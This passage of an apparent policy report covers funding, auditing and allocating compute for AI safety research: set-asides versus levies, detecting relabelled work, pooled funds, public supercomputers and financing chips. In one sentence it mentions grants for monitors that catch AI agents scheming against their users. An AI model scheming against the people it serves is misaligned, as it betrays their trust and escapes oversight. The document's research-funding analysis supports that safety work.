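| Capability research | 95% (customers can use all the freed chips) | 0.062 |
| Capability research | 45% (customers can use none of them) | 0.111 |

With a constant safety share of 14.8%, all of it taken from customers, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Better timing lowers it to 51%, with safety research getting more than a third of the compute at the beginning and returning to 5% by the halfway point in ability. This schedule works better because early knowledge reduces more of the later hazard, and because customers lose less early on, when the developer has fewer chips and weaker models. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead, the same approach lowers it to 14%. In both cases it removes nearly half of the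 total hazard.

Letting the regulator also cut capability research lowers the 51% by less than one point. This option helps much more if customers may lose a larger share of their services. Once the limit on that loss passes about 30%, research is the cheaper source of compute, even if customers can use all the freed chips later.

The answer also depends on how much compute capability research has to begin with. Taking one point out of 65 slows research less than taking one point out of 50. If research has more than about 64% of the compute at the start, it is the cheaper source whatever customers can use later. (This figure is close to 63.5% only by coincidence.)

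Anthropic's accounts seem to put it above that 64% level. According to its stock-market filing, serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73% went elsewhere. Gan concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from capability research. However, the 73% also covers free users, the company's own use of its models and some safety work. If those uses accounted for more than nine percentage points, the share left for capability research could be below 64%. In 2025, the figure corresponding to the 73% was 62%. One estimate that Gan cites puts research at only about half of OpenAI's compute spending that year.

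None of these probabilities is a forecast. Gan takes the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project and also tests a lower value of 25%. The assumed productivity of safety research comes from the same example, in which careful regulation could reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause. If safety research were a quarter as productive, the probability at full speed would be 97.9%, and a constant safety share of 14.5% would lower it only to 96.8%.

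Whether customers or research would be the cheaper source of compute also depends on how the value customers get from extra compute is assumed to grow, which nobody has measured well. In the main case, research would always be cheaper if that value grew with the fourth root of customers' compute instead of the square root, while customers would always be cheaper if it grew almost in proportion. Gan's model also assumes that no competitors react to the developer and that the regulator can see exactly how the developer uses its chips.

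The analysis is still useful for drafting a law, because a minimum for safety alone would let the developer choose which other uses of compute to cut. Gan argues that Anthropic already sells less compute than its customers would buy, in order to keep some for research. A company with those priorities would probably take the safety compute from customers. The AI Futures Project's two minimums, one for customers and one for safety, would prevent this. Compared with Gan's starting point, they add 25 percentage points for customers and 20 for safety, and take all 45 from capability research.

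### Catching relabelled work

The simplest way for a developer to meet a safety minimum is to relabel work it was going to do anyway, and current records would make this easy. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Gan notes that the estimate relied on best-effort labels and that the company plans its compute as a single pool, not by type of work.

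*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a much more detailed log. For every job, it would record the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it would also include the code and data, with links to any other jobs they started. For inference, it would record which model ran and whether the output later went into training. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs into categories, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks.

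Such a log could expose several kinds of relabelling:

| What a developer might do | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| Run a product team's experiment under a safety project's name | The job's owner, code and data |
| Use a safety experiment to produce training data for the next commercial model | Links from the experiment's output to later training jobs |
| Count idle or broken chips as safety compute | A separate record of idle time |
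| Give safety researchers the oldest chips | The type of chip, with published rates for converting between types |
| Run safety jobs only when nobody else wants the chips | Start times, and the times when researchers submitted their jobs |
| Count the filters that protect its products as research | A separate category for monitoring, linked to the conversations it checks |
| Move capability research to another company's machines | Contracts and invoices from cloud companies and data suppliers |

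The last trick is hard to catch because the work never appears in the developer's own log. It also makes the developer's total compute look smaller, which reduces the set-aside if the law defines it as a percentage of that total. The AI Futures Project worries about a similar trick in which a customer buys inference, uses it to produce training data and sells the data back to the developer. The proposal would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on data from their customers.

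An auditor can't examine every job in detail. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 projects that supposedly don't advance capability, chosen at random so that bigger projects are more likely to appear. If a fraction f of the compute in this category is relabelled capability work, the chance that at least one of the 30 picks lands on it is:

chance = 1 − (1 − f)^30

If a developer relabels 10% of the compute, the chance of catching it in a single report is 96%. If it relabels 1%, the chance is only 26% in a single report, but detection is almost certain over a year of fortnightly reports. The chance also depends on whether auditors recognise relabelled work. If they spot only one relabelled project in three, the chance of catching the 10% in a single report falls to 64%.

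Dean and Larsen think that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat. An error of that size would hardly matter for verifying a slowdown, which is their aim, because capability research might fall from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. But if they mean 6% of all the company's compute, the error is bigger than a 5% set-aside, so in the worst case an auditor couldn't be sure that the developer had delivered any of it.

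A safer rule would reserve particular machines. If a developer had to provide a named block of 5,000 chips, auditors could check every large job on that block without classifying the rest of the company's work. But the developer couldn't move safety jobs to whichever chips were free. The law would also need a way to adjust the number of chips, perhaps every two years, since a fixed block becomes a smaller share of the company's compute as the company grows.

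Even perfect records can't separate safety from capability when one experiment serves both. In some of Gan's cases, safety compute also advances capability a fifth as much as the same amount of compute spent on capability research. If a regulator doesn't know whether this is happening, the probability of catastrophe can be up to 5.9 percentage points higher than if it does. Knowing whether safety research is productive doesn't reduce that worst-case difference. By this measure, auditors should spend part of their time finding out what developers later do with the results of safety experiments.

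Auditors may soon have some of the access they need. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes plans for evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor figures such as the division of compute, with access similar to that of the company's own risk teams. Six AI and chip companies also accepted independent audits in a White House agreement in September 2026, but Gan notes that the agreement reserves no compute for safety research.

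Auditors can see much more than the public does. METR reviewed sensitive internal data for a November 2026 report on the speed of Anthropic's progress, and Anthropic redacted much of the report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. A safety set-aside would cause the same conflict between secrecy and public scrutiny whenever an experiment involved a developer's newest methods.

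Penalties matter as well as records. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their figures in documents where false statements carry penalties, such as financial reports. An executive who is personally liable for the numbers has a good reason to check them. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with whistleblowers could be enough if the penalties were harsh.

### Machine time or cash

A levy is much easier to verify than a set-aside. The tax office checks what a developer owes and whether it has paid, and the facility then decides what to run. Relabelling is hardly a problem, because the developer has no control over the money once it pays. With a set-aside, somebody has to inspect the work itself for as long as the rule lasts.

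That inspection would cost little compared with a large set-aside. Ten full-time auditors at METR's rate of $150 an hour would cost about $3 million a year for each developer. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to the filing that Gan cites, or about $22 billion a year at that rate. A 5% set-aside would be worth $1.1 billion a year, more than three times the cost of the example facility. The auditors would add less than 0.3% to the cost of the set-aside.

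A 5% minimum might change less than it appears to. If research took 70% of Anthropic's compute, the 6% of research compute that the company estimated it used for safety was already about 4% of its total. It could meet the minimum by adding about one percentage point, provided that all its existing safety work qualified.

The true cost of a set-aside doesn't appear in any public budget. Anthropic says that demand for its compute has usually exceeded what it has, so each reserved GPU-hour can mean a lost sale. If an hour costs developers $4 to provide and would have sold for $7, supplying the example facility's 87.6 million GPU-hours would cost them about $613 million in lost revenue, compared with $350 million for a levy. But a set-aside provides chips that already work, whereas a facility that collects cash has to find its chips in the same tight market.

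A set-aside in GPU-hours also keeps its value when rental prices rise, so it doesn't need to be indexed to prices. But if the law defines it as a percentage of the developer's compute, a company whose compute doubles every six months would owe four times as much after a year, whether or not researchers had that many useful experiments to run. Researchers also can't use GPU-hours to pay salaries or collect human baselines.

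The strongest argument for cash is researchers' independence. Researchers who work for a developer depend on it for their jobs as well as their compute. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. A developer can also choose questions that are unlikely to embarrass it. Publishing the results would make bad ones harder to hide, but the developer could still refuse to approve an experiment. Outside researchers are freer to choose their questions, but if they use the developer's machines, they may still have to reveal their tests before running them.

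For these reasons, a set-aside makes most sense for work that needs the weights of a closed model. The budget for the example facility included interpretability research on four frontier models, at 7.5 million GPU-hours each. If each developer provided the compute for its own model, it would reserve about 860 chips all year. At $4 per GPU-hour, that is $30 million of compute, or a little over 0.1% of what Anthropic spends on compute. The facility would need 30 million fewer GPU-hours, and the levy could fall from $350 million to $230 million. An outside body would choose the experiments, and the developer would be allowed to check only that nobody took the weights.

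The law should also specify what happens if a developer doesn't provide the compute, which OpenAI's pledge didn't do. The developer could have to pay for each missing GPU-hour at a rate well above what it would have earned from customers. At $10 an hour, a developer that withheld 2 million GPU-hours would pay $20 million. If it could earn only $14 million by selling those hours, it would be better off letting researchers use them.

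## Pooling contributions and sharing out the capacity

A levy and a compulsory set-aside both need a law. Without one, AI companies can still share the cost of a facility voluntarily, and some already pool money for safety research. The sums are small, probably in part because each company benefits from research the others pay for.

### Why five firms may build nothing

Suppose a testing facility costs 100 and is worth 40 to each of five firms. A firm that built it alone would lose 60, but if all five split the cost equally, each would pay 20 and gain 20 overall. However, a firm can often use the results without paying and gain the full 40, which economists call free-riding.

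| Firms that pay | Each pays | Each payer gains | Each non-payer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 20 | – |
| 4 | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 6.7 | 40 |
| 2 | 50 | −10 | 40 |

Three of the five firms are enough to make the facility worth building, but each firm would rather be one of the two that stay out, so if they all wait for the others, nobody builds it.

One remedy is a contract that binds only if all five firms sign. If one refuses, the others have no obligation to build, so it gets nothing instead of the 20 it would gain by signing.

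This works only if the firms would really give up the project after a refusal. If one firm stays out, the other four can still gain 15 each by writing a new contract among themselves, so a firm that expects this will refuse. A second firm can do the same, but a third cannot, because the remaining two would lose money by building. A group of three may therefore hold together better than a group of five, because each member knows that the project ends if it leaves.

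The contract can also fail if the firms value the facility differently. If one of them values it at 15, it won't pay 20, even though the five together value it at 175. The others could charge it 10 and pay 22.50 each. But once firms know that reporting a low valuation gets them a discount, they all have a reason to understate theirs.

Meta is already a prominent hold-out in the AI industry. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to launch a joint safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They are considering whether it should test models itself. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). A contract that needed Meta's signature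 might therefore never take effect. But Meta objects to joint oversight, and its reasons may have nothing to do with saving money.

Another remedy is for the government to match what firms give. Suppose the five firms can build a facility of any size, and each dollar spent on it is worth 40 cents to each firm. A firm that gives a dollar gets back 40 cents, so it gives nothing. If the government adds a dollar for every dollar a firm gives, the firm gets back 80 cents, still less than it gave. The government has to add $1.50 for the firm to break even. If it adds $2, the firm gets back $1.20 and has a reason to give, but taxpayers cover two-thirds of the cost.

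The firms can also match each other's contributions. If the other four each promise to add a dollar whenever the first one does, its dollar puts $5 in the pool, which is worth $2 to it. If only two others match, it still gets back $1.20. If only one does, it would get back 80 cents, so it keeps its money. But promising to match is voluntary, so a firm may prefer to let the others promise.

Public matching can reward developers for spending they would have done anyway. A developer that already spends $5 million a year on outside tests could send that money through the pool and collect $10 million in matching funds without spending any more. The government can reduce this problem by matching only what a firm gives above its past spending, if it can find out how much the firm spent.

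### What companies have given so far

The longest-running industry pool is the AI Safety Fund, which belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. These four companies and several philanthropic donors have contributed a little over $10 million since October 2023, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. If spent entirely on compute at $4 per GPU-hour, $10 million would buy 2.5 million GPU-hours, less than 3% of what the example facility offers in a year.

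The fund has made two rounds of grants. In the second, it gave more than $5 million to 11 groups chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and the University of Illinois is testing how well agents can carry out cyberattacks. The Forum intends to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles to safety research.

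Free-riding could explain why the pool is so small, but it may not be the cause. Developers may simply prefer to spend money on their own safety teams, where they control the work.

Governments can get larger contributions by offering to share the cost. The British government will give £100 million to its AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI's £100 million consists of compute and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic's contribution of up to £100 million covers model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and the British company Basecamp Research will contribute expertise and tools.

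The £300 million figure may overstate what the two companies are giving up. Suppose a developer charges $5 for tokens that cost it $2 to produce. Credits with a face value of £100 million would then cost the developer £40 million. They are worth the full £100 million to the lab only if it would otherwise have bought the same tokens at that price.

Still, the division of labour makes sense, because the government's cash can cover salaries and equipment, while the developers provide access that cash alone might not buy. A safety facility could use the same arrangement with two changes. The contract would state how many GPU-hours or tokens each developer owes, and would allow researchers to use them to test that developer's own models.

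The largest recent gift of compute for safety research is from the chip maker Nvidia, which in October 2026 pledged British researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years, as CNA reported. At $4 per GPU-hour, the annual $50 million would provide 12.5 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 1,400 chips all year. It would cover a seventh of the example facility.

All of it is for research on the safety and security of AI agents. The themes are secure agents, the security of open models, and ways to reduce real-world threats, according to Nvidia. Most of the compute will go to the wider British research community. The rest will support three named recipients:

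- **BOLD**, a laboratory led by the University of Oxford, works on AI systems that learn and adapt alongside people.
- **SOFAIR**, led by University College London (UCL), looks for new open-source designs for AI.
- **Imperial College London** will work on safety engineering and robotics.

Chips are most useful to groups that can already pay their staff. In June the government announced £60 million for AI laboratories at Oxford and UCL (Saran, 2026, *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*).

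Nvidia will pay cloud companies in its partner programme to provide the compute from data centres in Britain. When it announced the gift, it had not agreed on the providers, the technical design or the commercial terms, which will determine how much the gift is worth. $50 million rents about 2,080 H100s for a year at October's transaction price, but only about 530 of the much faster B300s at the late-November price. The recipients should ask for a fixed number of hours on a named chip, to avoid the vagueness of OpenAI's 20% pledge.

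Nvidia also benefits from donating, because its cloud partners use its chips and some of the research will use its security software, OpenShell. The five firms in the example had no such commercial reason to donate. The hours are just as useful to researchers either way.

### Public computers open to safety research

Safety researchers can also apply for time on public supercomputers. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public body, awards much of the time on Britain's AI Research Resource. The resource has included Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel chips, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*. Isambard-AI alone could supply 47.7 million GPU-hours a year running nonstop, more than half as many as the example facility.

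Applicants choose a route by size. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three:

| Route | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Researchers in universities, companies and other organisations |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Small and medium-sized organisations |
| Open Access | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Anyone whose project fits the priority areas |

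AI safety isn't one of the priority areas, which include fusion energy, materials and medical research. A safety group could apply under "AI for scientific discovery", which covers new algorithms and software, but the assessors score how well a project fits the priorities. The latest call, *AI open access call* (2026), offered about 8 million GPU-hours. The interpretability tools for one frontier model, estimated earlier at 7.5 million GPU-hours, would use almost all of that and would need more than five times the maximum award.

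The awards provide compute but no money. Public subsidy rules also require businesses and other non-academic organisations to pay part of a project's costs themselves. In industrial research, for example, donated compute can cover at most 70% of a small organisation's project costs. An organisation that received £700,000 worth of compute would have to find at least £300,000 for salaries and other expenses. This could exclude the small evaluation firms that most need help.

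Universities have used the machines for 414 projects, and an official evaluation found that capacity was sufficient at first but that demand was starting to strain it (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*). Another report for the government, by the consultancy Technopolis, put present demand at 33 billion to 40 billion H100-hours a year and estimated that national programmes meet about 15% of British demand. If both figures describe the same demand, these programmes supply at least 5 billion hours a year, about 100 times what Isambard-AI could provide, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or measure something else. An operator would learn more about demand from its own queue than from a forecast like this.

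The American counterpart is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the US National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024. It matches research proposals with time on government computers and with compute and credits that companies donate. Its first call was for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, so safety researchers could present their projects as safety work.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, led by Northeastern University, keeps large open models loaded on its machines for researchers to share. Researchers write experiments on their own computers and send them to the shared copy of a model, where the experiments can read and change the model's internal activity. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so holding it takes at least 11 H100s. Twenty groups with a copy each would tie up 220 chips. If they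 rarely run experiments at the same time, one shared copy on 11 chips might serve them all. Users register for access and their jobs wait in a queue, which works well for short experiments but less well for a training run that takes weeks.

### Ways to share out the hours

Queue prices can tell researchers when to run their jobs, but the operator still has to decide how many hours each group gets. The usual method for large awards is peer review. Britain's Open Access call uses a version in which the applicants review each other:

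1. Each applicant scores up to five other proposals. UKRI automatically rejects the proposal of anyone who misses the deadline.
2. UKRI divides the applicants into pools so that the scores they give can't affect the ranking of their own proposals. Marking down a rival therefore gains them nothing.
3. The scores put each proposal into one of three tiers. The top tier gets hours first, and the middle tier gets what is left.
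4. If a tier has more good proposals than hours, a partial lottery helps decide between them.

The lottery is a sensible way to choose between proposals that reviewers can't reliably tell apart. Peer review generally rewards a clear plan and a good record. The Open Access criteria include previous use of GPUs, which favours established groups.

Reviewing applications also takes a lot of work. The Alignment Project, the pooled fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute, reduced this by sifting applications before asking for full proposals. It received more than 800 applications, asked 101 applicants for full proposals and funded 60, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. If a first application takes 8 hours to write and a full proposal 40, the two stages took applicants about 10,400 hours in total, compared with 32,000 if all 800 had written full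 proposals.

Applicants can game peer review by asking for more than they need. UKRI's Innovator route, for awards of up to 150,000 GPU-hours, holds back part of the award until a project proves that its plan works, for example by using its first 10,000 hours. But a group can use 10,000 hours on almost anything, so finishing a first experiment would be better proof. Friends may also try to give each other high scores. If UKRI assigns each applicant five proposals at random from a pool of 100, the chance that an applicant reviews a particular friend's proposal is about 5%, and the chance that both review each other's is about one in 400.

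Applicants who enter a lottery more than once have a better chance of winning. The Innovator route lets each person lead only one application, but neither scheme limits how many an organisation can submit. A large laboratory could therefore enter ten similar projects, each led by a different person.

Peer review is too slow for urgent work. The last Open Access call closed on 17 July, and the earliest projects could start on 24 August, more than five weeks later. A developer might release its model before then.

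Equal credits are much quicker because the operator gives every qualified group the same number of hours without judging their plans in detail. The Gateway route comes close to this, with up to 10,000 GPU-hours for each successful project, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. That is enough to train the transcoder for the small Llama model described earlier about 70 times, so it helps a newcomer try an idea. Equal credits also protect unusual projects that reviewers might dislike.

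Equal shares are too small for large experiments. If the 8 million hours of the Open Access call were divided equally among 414 projects, each would get about 19,300, and nearly 390 of them would have to combine their shares to build one set of frontier interpretability tools. A group could also get more than its share by splitting into several. An operator can make that harder by giving credits to institutions or named lead researchers, although this penalises a university with several good teams.

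When groups bid credits for computing time, their bids show which weeks matter most to them. Suppose the facility has a million GPU-hours free in a busy week. One group bids 4 credits per GPU-hour for 600,000 GPU-hours, a second bids 3 for 400,000, and a third bids 2 for 500,000. The first two groups get their hours. If they pay the highest rejected bid, as in the Internet auction described earlier, they each pay 2 credits per GPU-hour. The third group can try again in a quieter week.

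Bidding with artificial money has worked outside computing. Since 2005 Feeding America, a network of food banks, has given its members an internal currency to bid for truckloads of donated food. Food banks that serve more people in need get more of it. A food bank with plenty of potatoes can save its currency to bid for cereal. Deciding how much currency each research group should get is harder, because nobody can measure how much science a group needs to do. The fairest allocation may be a small equal budget for every group plus a larger one that reviewers award every few years.

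Bidding rewards groups that plan ahead and know what their experiments are worth to them, but it also rewards hoarding. A group could save credits for months and then buy most of the hours in the week before a major release. A group with close ties to the developer could do this to keep evaluators out. Limiting each group to, say, a quarter of any week's hours would stop one group from doing this alone, but several could still coordinate their bids.

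Urgent tests therefore need reserved capacity that other work can use only while no test needs it. Finishing one of the $5 million evaluations in two weeks takes about 3,720 chips. Keeping that many idle all year would cost $130 million. Pausing interpretability jobs when a test arrives is far cheaper. If those jobs save their progress every three hours, an interruption loses an average of an hour and a half of work, worth about $22,000 across all 3,720 chips. On Britain's public supercomputers, the government can already pause other users' jobs for high-priority projects and urgent national needs.

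If some capacity is reserved for urgent tests, everyone will claim that their tests are urgent. To limit this, the operator can give each developer a fixed number of priority tests a year and charge the peak price for any more. A developer could also deliver its model late, leave the testers three days and then announce that independent researchers had examined it. To discourage this, the operator can require the model at least two weeks before release and publish the date it arrived.

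The example facility could combine all four methods:

| Type of work | Million GPU-hours a year | How the operator awards them |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before a release | 25 | Reserved lane, open to other jobs when no test needs it |
| Large research projects | 40 | Peer review, with a lottery between similar proposals |
| First experiments by 500 groups | 5 | Equal credits of 10,000 hours each |
| Everything else | 17.6 | Credits that groups bid |

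The first line covers the 20 large evaluations assumed in the budget. The second can cover the interpretability work on four frontier models if the developers don't provide the compute themselves. These amounts are only a starting point. For example, if groups use only half their starter credits, the operator should move the unused hours to another line the next year.

### Keeping donors out of the research

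A donor can influence research by deciding what a gift is for, even without rejecting any projects. Nvidia's compute is for work on AI agents, so researchers who want to study something else have to find compute elsewhere. A narrow gift does less harm when it is pooled with other money, because the pool's operator can run agent research on Nvidia's chips and use unrestricted funds for subjects that no donor chose.

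In 2024 the AI Safety Fund's eligibility rules limited grants to research on models that developers had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This was practical, since outsiders could rarely use unreleased models, but it also meant that the fund didn't pay for the tests most likely to delay a donor's product.

The fund originally had an independent administrator, the Meridian Institute, to keep its management separate from the donors. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members make the models that the grants are used to study, took over. Nothing suggests that the Forum has misused this position, but a pooled fund's rules should name a second independent administrator in case the first one closes.

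The Alignment Project has a better structure. OpenAI gave it $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that this money doesn't influence how the fund selects projects. A donor's own assurance is weak evidence, but the timing supports it, because experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals and OpenAI's money increased the number the fund could afford. A government institute also ran the selection, and more than a dozen other organisations back the fund.

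A facility that accepts gifts should put at least four protections in the contract.

Donors should have no veto over projects or publication. They can reasonably ask for advance notice of a security flaw so that they can fix it before attackers read about it. The contract should set a period, such as 60 days, after which the researchers can publish whether or not the donor has fixed the flaw.

Commitments also need to last several years, because a donor that decides each year whether to renew can punish an unwelcome result without breaking any rule. If a company that contributes $50 million a year must give two years' notice, it still owes $100 million after it decides to leave. Government funds need multi-year commitments too. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute promised that the Alignment Project would open its next round that summer, but the institute later said in *The Alignment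 Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

Conflict-of-interest rules have to cover the people who choose the projects. Anyone who works for a donor, holds its shares or left it within the past two years shouldn't judge proposals to test its models or its competitors' models. This is difficult because the field is small and many of the best reviewers have worked for a frontier developer. The facility could let reviewers with a conflict answer technical questions and leave the scoring to others.

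Finally, the operator should publish each project's name, compute hours, chip type, waiting time and funder. It should also publish how many proposals to test each donor's models it rejected. If reviewers accept 40% of proposals in general but only 10% of those to test one donor's models, outsiders can ask why. Sensitive tests can appear under a general description until the results are safe to release.

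As with set-asides, cash makes independence easier to protect. Once the cash is in a common account, researchers needn't know whose money pays for their work. Researchers using model credits always know who donated them, and the donor can see every question they send. Machine time from a cloud company that doesn't develop its own frontier models protects independence better than model credits but less well than cash.

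### Competition law

Competition law allows rivals to pay for research together, as long as their agreement doesn't unreasonably restrict competition, for example by fixing prices or dividing up customers. In the United States, a 1984 law requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against any harm to competition. Companies that notify the authorities of a research venture and then lose a lawsuit over it normally owe only the actual damages, instead of three times that amount.

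The EU automatically exempts some joint research, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%. The biggest AI developers could easily exceed that limit, and they would then have to show that their agreement does more good than harm.

The main danger of a joint fund is the information that passes between its members. If contributions depend on compute spending, each company has to disclose that spending, and it should do so to an independent accountant who tells each member only what it owes. Bookings for the reserved lane would reveal when each developer plans to release a model, so only the operator's staff should see them.

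The members should also avoid agreeing on anything beyond the fund. Five developers that each pay 20 for a testing facility face fairly little risk under competition law. If they also agree to raise their prices to cover the cost, or not to release a model before a certain date, a court could treat that as a restriction of competition, even if safety was the reason. The facility should accept smaller developers on fair terms as well, because customers may come to expect its tests, and a company that couldn't get them would struggle to compete.

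A statutory levy avoids most of these problems because the law requires the companies to pay, so they don't have to agree on anything with each other.

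## Owning or renting the machines, and how compute differs from land and roads

Once the money arrives, the operator of the example facility can buy chips, rent them by the hour, or reserve them for several years. Chips become obsolete much faster than land, roads, oil and the other valuable assets that governments have long experience of taxing and paying for. This limits how far governments can copy what worked for those assets, because it affects how to tax chips, how to borrow for them and how big the levy has to be.

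### Land, roads and oil money

Land is the usual model for an efficient tax. Georgists, who follow the nineteenth-century writer Henry George, want governments to tax the value of land but not of the buildings on it. Doucet, in *Does Georgism Work?*, describes a plot that costs $10,000 and rents for $500 a year. A tax on the whole of that rent takes $500 a year, or 5% of the price. The owner loses money but can't respond by making less land, so the country has as much of it as before. Doucet is a Georgist, but he cites economists as far apart as Paul Krugman and Milton Friedman who accept this point. (Krugman doubts that a land tax could raise enough to run a modern state.)

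A tax on chips can reduce the supply because chipmakers decide how many to make. The total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *ai chip production*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. A heavy tax would slow that growth or send the chips to another country. A surprise tax on chips that companies already own would be closer to a land tax, since those chips already exist. But it would work only once, because buyers would expect another and order fewer chips. So the argument for taxing land can't justify a large tax on chips.

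A 30-year loan suits a road better than it suits chips. A road lasts for decades, so a government can repay a 30-year bond with money from people who are still driving on it. Suppose the example facility bought 10,000 chips for $500 million with a 30-year loan at 5% interest. It would pay only $32.5 million a year at first. After five years, when the chips were due for replacement, it would still owe $458 million and would have to borrow another $500 million. By the sixth generation of chips, it would be repaying six loans at once, at $195 million a year. With five-year loans, it would pay about $115 million a year throughout and would finish repaying each loan by the time it replaced the chips.

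A country can sell its oil, invest the proceeds and live on the returns after the oil runs out. An endowment could fund the facility in the same way. If a donor gives the facility $500 million in shares and it spends 4% of that a year, it has $20 million a year indefinitely, enough to rent about 570 H100s at $4 an hour. The same amount given as chips would provide 10,000 of them, which would last about five years. Unused GPU-hours also can't be saved for later, unlike oil, which can stay in the ground until the price improves. If the whole facility stood idle for a weekend, it would lose 480,000 GPU-hours, worth $1.9 million.

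An endowment of money could pay for chips, but at 4% a year it would need $8.75 billion to replace the levy, as much as the levy would raise in 25 years.

### A tax that lets anybody buy

Some assets are hard to tax because only the owner knows what they are worth. In 1965 the economist Arnold Harberger proposed that owners name the value themselves. Under a Harberger tax, owners pay a percentage of the price they name and must sell to anyone who offers that price. An owner who names a low price pays less tax but is more likely to have to sell.

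Weyl and Zhang (2016), in *Ownership of the Means of Production*, showed that this can also get assets to the people who value them most. Suppose a licence is worth 100 to its owner, and the only possible buyer is equally likely to value it at any amount from 0 to 200. With no tax, the owner does best by asking 150. The buyer accepts a quarter of the time. In another quarter of cases, the buyer values the licence at between 100 and 150, so no sale happens even though a lower price would have benefited both sides. A tax of 25% of the named price lowers the owner's best price to 125, and a tax of 50% lowers it to 100, which is what the licence is worth to the owner.

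The price falls because a higher price always raises the owner's tax, but brings in more money only if the buyer accepts it. Weyl and Zhang proved that owners name their true value when the tax rate equals the chance of a sale at that value. In the example, that rate is 50%, because the buyer values the licence at more than 100 half the time.

In real markets, far fewer assets change hands in a year, so the rate should be much lower. It should also stay below the rate that makes owners declare their true valuations, because the tax discourages them from improving what they own. Weyl and Zhang suggest setting the rate at half the share of similar assets normally sold each year. In their calibration, this gives a tax of about 2.5% a year, which raises the value the assets create by about 4%.

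They recommend the tax for licences to use public resources, such as oilfields, fishing grounds and radio frequencies. A radio licence can change hands without anybody moving a machine, but a cluster of AI chips can't. The frontier training run assumed earlier, of 50 million GPU-hours, would take almost seven months on 10,000 chips. If a buyer forced a sale in the fifth month, the owner would have to stop the run, erase the confidential model weights and find another 10,000 chips to continue.

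The owner could protect itself by naming a very high price during the run and a lower one afterwards. But *Self-Funding Harberger Taxes*, an essay about copyrights, lists constant updating as a drawback, and adds that few companies would sign a long contract with an owner who might have to sell at any moment. The risk is worse for a testing facility, because a developer that feared a test result could buy the machines running the test. At $500 million, all 10,000 chips would cost about 0.2% of what Amazon plans to invest this year.

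A Harberger tax is also unnecessary for standard chips, because a tax office could estimate their value from published rental prices without asking the owner. In December 2026, S&P Global Energy announced daily price assessments for renting four Nvidia models, from the H100 to the B300. A 2.5% tax would also be heavy. If a chip loses a fifth of its purchase price each year, the tax adds up to 7.5% of that price over five years, or 150 times the 0.05% levy.

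### Sites and power connections

Some parts of a data centre do resemble land. A site with a large power connection is hard to copy because building a power grid takes years, and more money can't speed it up much. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a Chinese market report, calls the power supply a key constraint on further growth, and Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, makes a similar point. S&P Global Energy estimates that the world will need more than 60 gigawatts of extra data centre capacity by the end of 2030 just to house the expected GPU servers.

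A power connection also outlasts the chips it supplies, and it becomes more useful as chips improve. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* covers a benchmark in which one megawatt could run 2,600 AI agents at once on H200s and 61,400 on GB300s. At that rate, a 14-megawatt connection, enough for 10,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, would run about 36,000 agents on H200s and 860,000 on GB300s.

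The facility could therefore take out a long loan for the building and the power connection, as governments do for roads, and a short loan for the chips. A government that already owns suitable land could contribute the site, and the levy would then pay for the machines.

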